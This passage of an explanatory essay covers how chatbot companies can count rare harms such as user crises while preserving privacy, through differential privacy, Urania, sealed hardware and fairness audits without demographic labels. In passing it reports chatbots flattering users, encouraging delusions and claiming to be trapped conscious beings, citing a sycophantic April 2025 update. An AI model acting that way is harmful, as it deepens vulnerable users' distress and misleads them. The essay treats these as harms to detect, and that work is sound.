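In the setup described so far, the company adds the noise itself, so it sees the true data. Users who don't trust the company can have their phones add noise to the data before sending it. Survey researchers have used a version of this method since the 1960s to ask embarrassing questions.

Suppose software on each phone decides whether its owner has been in crisis this week, yes or no. The phone sends the true answer with a probability of 73% and the opposite answer with a probability of 27%. Since 73 ÷ 27 is about e, this satisfies the definition at ε = 1. Anyone who receives a "yes" can't be at all sure that it is true, but the company can still estimate the total:

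estimated number in crisis = (number of "yes" answers − 0.269 × number of users) ÷ 0.462

If 1,500 of a million users are in crisis, the company should expect about 269,634 "yes" answers, compared with 268,941 if nobody is. The difference is only 693, and the number of "yes" answers varies by about 443 through chance alone. Dividing 443 by 0.462 gives a typical error of about 960 people. The estimate for 1,500 people in crisis could easily be anywhere from below zero to more than 3,000, and a group of 20 would be undetectable.

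Adding users improves the estimate only slowly, because the error in the count also grows, in proportion to the square root of the number of users. If 20 in every million users were being harmed, the company would need about 58 billion users to estimate the number harmed to within a fifth.

### Why it can't raise an alarm about one person

Differential privacy conceals how much any one record affects the result, whereas an alert about a person is useful only if it depends heavily on that person's record. Take an alert that catches 90% of crises, so it stays silent for 10% of the people in crisis. Replacing a person's crisis conversations with ordinary ones changes one record, so at ε = 1 it can change the probability of silence by a factor of at most e:

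chance of silence for someone not in crisis ≤ 2.72 × 10% ≈ 27%

false-alarm rate ≥ 100% − 27% = 73%

The alert must therefore fire for at least 73% of the people who are not in crisis. Kairouz and colleagues prove the general rule that the false-alarm rate plus e^ε times the miss rate is at least 1 − δ. In a million users of whom 1,500 are in crisis, the alert would find 1,350 of them and wrongly flag about 727,000 others. The classifier in the earlier examples wrongly flagged 9,985.

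This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no algorithm can get around it. The company could only raise the privacy budget, ε. To match the earlier classifier, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, ε would have to be at least 4.5. An alert could then multiply the odds that the person is in crisis by 90. The alert is useful because it provides this information, which the person may have wanted to hide.

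The limit applies to whatever other people can see. A variant called *joint* differential privacy restricts what everyone else learns from a person's data but not what that person receives, so it allows a helpline banner that appears only on the user's own screen. An alert to a parent or a reviewer is still subject to the limit.

Privacy methods can also cause aid programmes to miss people in need. In 2020 the government of Togo used mobile phone records to decide who was poor enough to receive emergency cash. Kohli and Blumenstock simulated the programme with standard privacy methods, including differential privacy, applied to the records. Nationally, these methods would have wrongly excluded between 115,000 and 240,000 more poor people.

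One proposed guarantee, weaker than ordinary differential privacy, hides the differences between similar people but not between very different ones. At one setting it added only about 2,000 wrongful exclusions. However, its score for stopping an attacker from telling likely values in someone's data from unlikely ones was under 7%, compared with about 84% for ordinary differential privacy. This may be a good trade-off when the secret is how often someone phones at night. It would be a poor one for a chatbot, where the secret is whether someone is in crisis, because people in crisis are very different from people who are fine and the guarantee would not hide that difference.

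Kearns and colleagues propose a different method, designed with terrorism and epidemics in mind. It searches a social network for members of a targeted group and guarantees privacy only to people outside that group. If the targeted group were suicidal users, the method would not hide who they were, though they have the most to lose from being identified.

Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, call finding unusual records and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks". They count the unusual records rather than identify them, and look for the combinations of traits where such records are most common. A company could do the same with harmful conversations, but the differential privacy guarantee would not cover any alerts about individuals.

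### Urania

Counting is straightforward when the company knows what to count. Clio discovers topics by itself, but without a mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google Research built a similar system that has one. It works as follows:

1. *Private clustering.* As in Clio, software turns a summary of each conversation into numbers. A differentially private version of k-means then finds the centres of the clusters. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
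2. *Noisy sizes.* The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that seem too small.
3. *Fixed keywords.* For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the number of times each keyword appears and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. *Summaries.* A language model writes a description of the cluster from these keywords alone.

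The last step uses no privacy budget, because computing something from a differentially private result alone can't make that result less private. The model can't reveal a widow's name, since it never receives her conversation. Occasionally the model describes an empty cluster, because noise can make one look big enough to keep. The system gives such a cluster random keywords to hide that it is empty.

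Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They treated the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio as the truth and measured what share of them Urania also found. The table gives the total privacy budget for each setting, including 1 for building the keyword list from the conversations.

| Setting | Clustering | Keyword counts | Cluster sizes | Keyword list | Total ε | Topics covered |
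|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.72 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 0.46 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.27 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.08 |

Without noise, the system covered 91% of the topics. As the privacy budget decreased from 17 to 5, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, mainly because the private clustering placed many centres far from any real conversations.

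The first reduction in the privacy budget, from 17 to 14, is the most worrying for anyone looking for rare harms. The number of clusters fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically drops certain types of conversation, though they can't tell which. Small and unusual topics are the most likely candidates, since a few conversations have little influence on the position of a noisy cluster centre.

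Even the "high privacy" setting is weak by the standards of the definition. A budget of 5 allows one conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 148. A budget of 17 allows a factor of 24 million, which rules out almost nothing. These are worst cases, and the real leakage may be much smaller. The guarantee also covers only single conversations, so for someone with 50 conversations, a budget of 5 could become 250 in the worst case. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users as an open problem.

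*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) also measures leakage directly. It uses 100 invented conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical subject, and tests whether an attacker can tell from the summaries if that conversation was included. The attacker's area under the curve was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system (0.5 is guessing). The paper concludes that Urania offers "significantly stronger protection", but the test had only 200 runs for each system, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. Urania's mathematical guarantee is better evidence of protection than this experiment.

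LLM judges preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62 to 70% of comparisons, possibly because common keywords produce tidy descriptions, but both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when scored separately. The private summaries can also omit what the user asked about. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private system filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

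A conversation about suicide could disappear in the same way if none of the 200 keywords fits it. A company could prevent this by adding words such as "self-harm" and "delusion" to the list by hand. This would not reduce users' privacy, since nobody has to look at their conversations to think of the words.

### Sealed hardware

Urania protects users from people who read its results. The company that runs it still has every conversation, and its employees could read them or run another program on them. Randomising answers on users' phones removes this risk but makes the count too inaccurate to use. Google has another approach that keeps the count accurate.

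It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the computer's owner can't see what is happening inside. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. Google uses this to study Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. Cheu and colleagues describe the process:

1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it, and with what privacy settings.
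2. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the service holding the decryption keys runs in sealed hardware, and that its software and the policy appear in a public log.
3. The key service releases keys only to the programs on the list, which also run in sealed hardware.
4. One of these programs, a small language model, answers a set question about each transcript, such as what it is about.
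5. Another program adds up the answers, adds noise and releases only the totals.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a similar check in another system, where the public can audit the code in advance and each phone confirms that the sealed hardware is running that exact code.

Outsiders can compare Google's published code with the log without Google's cooperation. The system also enforces the privacy budget. The key service records which uploads a program has already used and stores this record with the keys, so Google can't erase the record and start again without losing access to the data.

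Analysts can change the question whenever they like. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) give the example "is the user frustrated?" They say that even a question designed to single out one user would reveal nothing about that person, or, more precisely, no more than the privacy budget allows.

The table compares the designs for a yes-or-no question to a million users at ε = 1.

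| Design | What the company sees | What readers see | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | Everyone's true answer | The exact total | 0 |
| Company adds noise | Everyone's true answer | A noisy total | 1.4 |
| Phones randomise answers | Randomised answers | A very noisy total | 960 |
| Sealed hardware adds noise | A noisy total | A noisy total | 1.4 |

The last row depends on the hardware working as intended. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might still learn something from the length of encrypted messages or from a program's running time or pattern of memory use. In a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon notes that current hardware has known attacks against it. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer not to collude with Google. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a design that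 adds cryptography to the hardware, so that users don't have to rely on either one alone.

The scope of the guarantee is also easy to misread. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the Recorder results as private at ε = 1 for each user, but Cheu and colleagues write that the system protects each upload. The two descriptions agree only if each phone uploads once in the period covered. A lack of standards makes such claims harder to assess, and NIST, the US standards institute, has published guidelines to help organisations do so.

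A bigger gap for chatbots is that the company usually has its own copy of the messages, which also weakens detection on the user's device. The protection is complete only if the chatbot also runs in sealed hardware, as some of Apple's and Meta's AI features do, or if the company keeps no readable copy.

The models that run inside are still small. According to Tandon, Google's system uses a model with four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to process up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. Such a model can probably recognise a business meeting, but early mania is much harder to recognise.

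### Finding rare harms anyway

One of Tandon's slides shows transcripts sorted into reminders, business meetings and an "alien encounter". The system withholds the last category because it is too rare. This is the right decision for privacy, but it may hide a user the safety team needs to find, since someone who describes meeting aliens may have a chatbot that is encouraging a delusion.

The best remedy is to decide in advance what to count. When software discovers categories on its own, even the name of a category can expose someone, so the system has to withhold any that seem too small. If the system uses Liu and colleagues' method for selecting keywords, with ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the cut-off is 14 conversations when each can contribute one label and 66 when each can contribute five. A category the company listed beforehand needs no cut-off, so the system can publish a noisy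 count for "possible delusion" even if the true number is 3 or zero.

The noise required also depends on how harm is defined. If a harmful conversation is one that meets a written rule, replacing one conversation changes the count by at most 1. If it is one that looks unlike the others, the change can be much larger, because replacing one conversation can make several others look unusual. Okada and colleagues calculate the change for records described by two numbers, counting a record as unusual if it has fewer than k neighbours. One record can then change the count by as much as 5k + 1, which is 51 when k is 10. At ε = 1 that would require typical noise of about 72, although they also develop a method that usually needs less.

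Open-ended searching can also exhaust the privacy budget. Ten yes-or-no traits can form 1,023 combinations, too many to ask about separately within any reasonable budget. Even ten separate questions that share a budget of 1 would each have typical noise of 14. Combining them into a single question with ten possible answers reduces the noise to about 2.8, because replacing one conversation can change at most two of the ten counts. However, a conversation involving both self-harm and a delusion then has to be counted under only one heading.

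A company can't use questions chosen in advance to find harms nobody has thought of. Few people would have listed "the chatbot convinces users that it is a trapped, conscious being" before users began to report it. To learn what to ask, the company still needs complaints and researchers who read chats donated by volunteers.

Counting over a longer period helps because the noise doesn't grow with the count. If a company finds 20 harmful conversations a month, it will find about 240 in a year, with the same typical noise of 1.4 if it protects single conversations. But OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would have done a lot of damage before an annual count revealed it. To protect whole users rather than single conversations, the company would also have to add enough noise to hide everything a person wrote that year, or discard some of it.

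Larger samples have the same advantage without the delay. Ten times as many conversations should contain ten times as many harmful ones, again with the same noise. But software then examines more people's private conversations, and users lose some of the protection that random sampling gives them. If a company analyses a random 1% of conversations at ε = 1 and nobody else knows which ones it chose, the effective budget for any one conversation is only about 0.02.

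Neither a larger sample nor a larger privacy budget corrects the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 20 of a million conversations are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. The company will count about 1,000 false cases along with the 20 real ones, and a larger sample will increase both in proportion. Privacy noise of 1.4 cases is trivial by comparison. For very rare harms, a company would often gain more from a second, stricter check on each flag than from a larger privacy budget.

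Finally, a company could reserve most of its privacy budget for rare harms, because common behaviour can be measured with a small share. Suppose it allows a total of 1 per person each month, with 0.8 for a count of users in danger and 0.2 for questions about how people use the product. The typical noise would be about 1.8 for the safety count and 7 for the product count. An error of 7 matters little in a figure such as 40,000 people who asked for recipes.

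Deciding who controls the reserve is harder. A product team could describe almost any question as a safety question, and a company that uses its whole allowance on known harms will have none left if a new one appears later that month. Sealed hardware could help, since the policy attached to each upload can limit which programs the company uses on it and how often. The allowance also adds up if it renews every month, so someone who keeps using the chatbot for a year will have a total budget of 12, which allows a factor of more than 160,000.

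## Checking detection for groups nobody has recorded

A detector may work well for most adults and badly for teenagers, dialect speakers or people with psychosis. A count of missed crises, with or without privacy noise, doesn't show whose crises were missed. Checking for such gaps requires knowing which users belong to those groups, and a company that avoids profiling deliberately doesn't record that.

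### From 0% to 100%

Suppose 1,000 users are in crisis, 100 of them teenagers, and a detector misses 200 of the 1,000, or 20%. If all 200 are adults, it missed no teenagers. If the 200 include every teenager, it missed them all. The teenagers' own miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In general, for a group that makes up a given share of all cases:

lowest possible miss rate = max(0, group's share + overall miss rate − 1) ÷ group's share

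highest possible miss rate = min(group's share, overall miss rate) ÷ group's share

Real audits run into the same problem. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot. An LLM judge picked out 800 that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot's safety classifier had flagged 456 of these, and clinicians who reviewed the other 344 confirmed that it had missed 80, though Ash still gave crisis resources in 77 of those. If all 456 flags were correct, the classifier missed about 15% of the cases. It could still have missed all or none of the cases from a group that accounted for a tenth of the total.

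Partial information can narrow the range without anyone finding out which users are teenagers. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users in crisis mention school, and a survey suggests that 80 of those 100 are teenagers. The detector missed 60 of the 100. At most 20 of those 60 can be adults, so at least 40 are teenagers. The other 20 teenagers are among the 900 users who didn't mention school, and the detector may have missed anywhere from none to all of them. It therefore missed between 40 and 80 of the 100 teenagers, which is at least twice the overall rate.

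Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show how to calculate the narrowest range for the gap between groups that such clues can justify. They also prove that, without strong extra assumptions, even unlimited data can't give a single answer unless the clues perfectly predict either the trait or the outcome. When they used county and income as clues to race in 14,903 mortgage applications, the ranges for the gap in approval rates were wide and included zero. Genetic markers gave much narrower ranges in a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, because the markers are closely related to both race and the right dose. But genetic data are also a special category under the GDPR, and the most useful clues tend to be almost as sensitive as the trait.

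### How guessed labels mislead

Many analysts guess each person's group instead of calculating a range. US lenders generally can't ask car loan applicants about their race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated it from surnames and addresses. Its analysis supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. Later studies found that this method tends to exaggerate gaps between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why.

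In their example, 100 people apply for loans in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood, where 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B, and refuses everyone in the poor one, where 30 belong to A and 70 to B. The approval rates are therefore 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assumes that everyone in the rich neighbourhood belongs to A and everyone in the poor one to B will report a gap of 100 points, because the 30 members of B who got loans are counted as A and the 30 members of A who were refused are counted as B.

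Chen and colleagues also tried weighted guesses, counting each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B. This gives the correct answer here because the lender treats everyone in the same neighbourhood alike. In their other example, the lender favours B within each neighbourhood and the true gap is 10 points. Hard guesses give a gap of 46 points, and weighted guesses give about 18. On about 17 million real mortgage records that included race, hard guesses overstated the gaps and weighted guesses understated them.

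Guessed labels could hide a gap in crisis detection. Suppose 100 people with psychosis are in crisis. Sixty describe their symptoms openly, and the detector catches 54 of them. The other 40 hide their symptoms, and it catches only 10. Software that guesses diagnoses from messages would probably label only the 60 who describe their symptoms, so the measured miss rate would be 10%, when the true rate is 36%.

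### Where detectors differ

Most of the evidence concerns language and dialect. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes small safety classifiers that did better in English even though they were trained on English and ten African languages together. Machine translation is an inexpensive way to make more test messages, but bad translations could lower the scores. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026), which covers detecting depression and suicidal thoughts in six languages, examines translation quality for this reason.

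For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), African American annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English labelled the emotions in tweets that used the dialect heavily. The paper used such labels to test emotion detection models, which wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in these tweets as in General American English. A crisis detector with this fault might mistake a desperate user for a hostile one.

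*Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that the safety filters of image generators can block harmless prompts written in a dialect and miss toxic ones. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than in standard American English, while another caught toxic prompts about 2 points less often when they were in a dialect. A comparison with typing errors suggests that unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the gaps. These filters look for unacceptable images rather than despair, so the results don't measure how often dialect causes errors in a crisis detector.

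Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) warn in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that comparing the best-served group with the worst can also show a gap where none exists. If a detector missed 20% of crises in each of ten languages, and an evaluator tested 50 crises per language, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17 points between the best and worst scores.

The evidence on age is less direct. *YouthSafe* (2025) presents 12,449 labelled snippets of conversation covering 78 risks to young people, such as grooming and emotional overreliance, and finds that widely used moderation models do substantially worse than a model built for the purpose. This shows that the models miss risks typical of youth, but not that they miss the same crisis more often when a teenager describes it. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) also points out that young people can find content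 harmful that adults consider harmless. If adults label the test set, a detector will not be penalised for missing such content.

The nearest figures to a breakdown by diagnosis are for types of crisis. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) gives a recall of 96.7% for suicide, 96.2% for psychosis and 91.7% for eating disorders. The filter missed 10 of about 120 eating disorder cases and 4 of about 120 suicide cases, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures also group messages by topic, not by who wrote them. If someone with psychosis wrote about suicide in an unusual way, the message would count under suicide, and the high recall for that category would not show whether the filter tends to miss such messages.

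### Where labels could come from

Invented demographic details can partly substitute for real labels. *HALF* (2025) describes a test that removes demographic clues from real posts about suicide, then inserts 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age to see whether a model's predictions change. But the rest of each post stays the same, so the test would miss differences in writing style, which may be the main difference between a real teenager's posts and a real 50-year-old's.

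Volunteers can state their traits for a study and let clinicians check for crises the detector missed, but finding enough crises is difficult. Measuring a miss rate of about 20% to within 10 points takes roughly 60 crises from the group in question. If 0.15% of the group are in crisis in a given week, as in OpenAI's estimate for all users, researchers would have to follow about 40,000 members for a week or 800 for a year. Recruiting through clinics would require far fewer people, though patients in treatment may write differently from people who have never told a doctor about their condition.

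**Donated conversations** already exist, so outsiders can run several detectors on the same text. A study like Zaman and Garimella's could ask donors about diagnoses as well as age, gender and country. Both methods probably underrepresent people who hide their illness, who are also the people a detector is most likely to miss.

**Guessed labels used only in totals** avoid attaching a guess to anyone's account. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes a version called quantification, which estimates how common a group is in a batch of people without having to label each person correctly. In the example of 1,000 users in crisis, the detector missed 200 and caught 800. Suppose that software correctly labels 80% of teenagers but also labels 10% of adults as teenagers, and that it finds 62 "teenagers" among the missed users and 108 among those caught. Without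 correction, these labels give teenagers a miss rate of 36%. The analyst can correct for the software's known errors by subtracting 10% from the labelled share of each batch and dividing by 70% (80% minus 10%). This gives 60 teenagers among the missed users and 40 among those caught, so the miss rate is 60%. The correction works only if the software makes the same errors in both batches. Teenagers who write like adults may be harder both to label and to help, which would make the estimate wrong. Someone also has to measure the error rates on people whose ages are known, so a smaller version of the labelling problem remains.

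A cruder check uses the demographics of areas rather than individuals. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* also linked tweets to census areas and found that models detected more anger where more African Americans lived (a correlation of 0.27). This didn't require knowing any writer's race, but it can't show whether the models misread those tweets or the writers were angrier.

**Training for the worst-served group** tries to reduce a gap without measuring it. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues at Stanford noted that ordinary training minimises the average error, which can leave a small group badly served. If its members stop using the product, the next round of data contains even fewer of them. Their method assumes only that no group is smaller than some minimum share, and minimises the error for the worst-served set of people of at least that size, whoever they are. In practice, this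 concentrates training on the examples the model handles worst, some of which will be mislabelled or impossible to classify rather than typical of a neglected group. A company would also still need labels to check whether the method worked for people with psychosis.

### Project Lighthouse

Another option is to let a separate body assign the labels. Airbnb, the home rental company, has done this in the United States since 2020, after Black guests reported that hosts were turning them away. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe the system, called Project Lighthouse:

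1. Airbnb lists how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected. It then blurs the numbers until every row matches at least k − 1 others, a property called *k-anonymity*, and replaces the account number with a random one.
2. It sends the random number, first name and profile photo to an outside partner, encrypted so that only the partner can read them. Airbnb keeps no link between the random number and the account.
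3. People at the partner, not software, record what race they perceive. They return only the random number and the label.
4. Airbnb joins the labels to the blurred table, changes some at random so that no set of matching rows has a single race, and removes the random numbers. It deletes the table after 30 days.

For example, suppose k = 2 and one guest has one acceptance and one rejection, while another has one acceptance and two rejections. The blurring changes both records to "1 acceptance, 1.5 rejections". A guest with 11 acceptances resembles nobody else, so the system drops that row.

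In simulations with 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests, the anonymisation made the smallest change Airbnb could reliably detect up to 20% larger, which a larger sample can offset. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to check, without using the race labels, how much the anonymisation has damaged the data.

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of bookings in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. By 2023 the figures were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap had fallen from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. Airbnb partly credits changes such as letting more guests book without a host's approval. The improvement looks smaller in terms of failures, because bookings by guests perceived as Black failed 1.46 times as often as those by guests perceived as white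 in 2021 and 1.37 times as often in 2023.

The separation would be useful for a chatbot company, but other parts of the design don't transfer well. A stranger can record perceived race from a photo but not psychosis, so the partner would have to be something like a clinic that already knows the diagnoses of patients who agreed to take part. Basu and colleagues also aim mainly to prevent large-scale misuse, since anyone who wants to target a few guests by race can look at their photos. A leaked diagnosis, however, would reveal something people couldn't already see. The system also drops unusual rows, and in a chatbot's data one of those might belong to a person who talks to it all night.

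### What the AI Act allows

In the EU, a company that wants to check its detector for bias against people with psychosis needs a legal basis for using health data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act used to give one, but only to providers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it in July with Article 4a, which also covers companies that provide or use other AI systems, including the many chatbots that aren't classed as high-risk. For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Bias that makes a detector overlook suicidal people with psychosis should meet this condition.

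Using the data must be strictly necessary, a standard that Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the lawmakers reinstated during negotiations. The company must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the company documents it.
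- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Article 4a's first condition requires a company to consider using invented users before real ones. The fourth could rule out a system like Lighthouse, in which sensitive labels pass from one organisation to another, even though that separation protects people. A company can avoid these conditions by using volunteers, because it doesn't need Article 4a if they give explicit consent under the GDPR. Checking how well detection works for teenagers is simpler, since age isn't a special category of data.

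Article 4a permits companies to look for bias in chatbots, but it "does not create any obligation" to do so. At least under this article, a company that doesn't want to know how its detector treats people with psychosis can choose not to check.

### Whether to collect labels at all

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed people who work on algorithmic fairness. Many couldn't get the demographic data they needed, often because of privacy law or their employers' caution. Andrus and colleagues argue that unmeasured harm continues, and that the people it affects lack the figures they need to demand a remedy. A company that has never looked for bias can truthfully report that it has found no evidence of it.

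Critics reply that labels expose the people they are meant to protect. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped it remove them from their homes and intern them. The counts contained no names, so publishing only totals does not fully answer this objection. Kallus and colleagues note that many patients don't want to tell health organisations their race because they fear discrimination. In 2022 Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve also wrote about the risks of collecting demographic data, including surveillance and categories that misrepresent people.

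The critics are right to object to a permanent label on every account, because labeling accounts to test the detector would recreate the health file it was supposed to make unnecessary. Their objection is weaker against a study of several hundred consenting patients whose clinic holds the labels and destroys them afterwards. Even then, the patients take a risk mostly for the benefit of others. The company should commit in advance to publishing the result and fixing any serious gap, because otherwise the patients may have disclosed a diagnosis for nothing.
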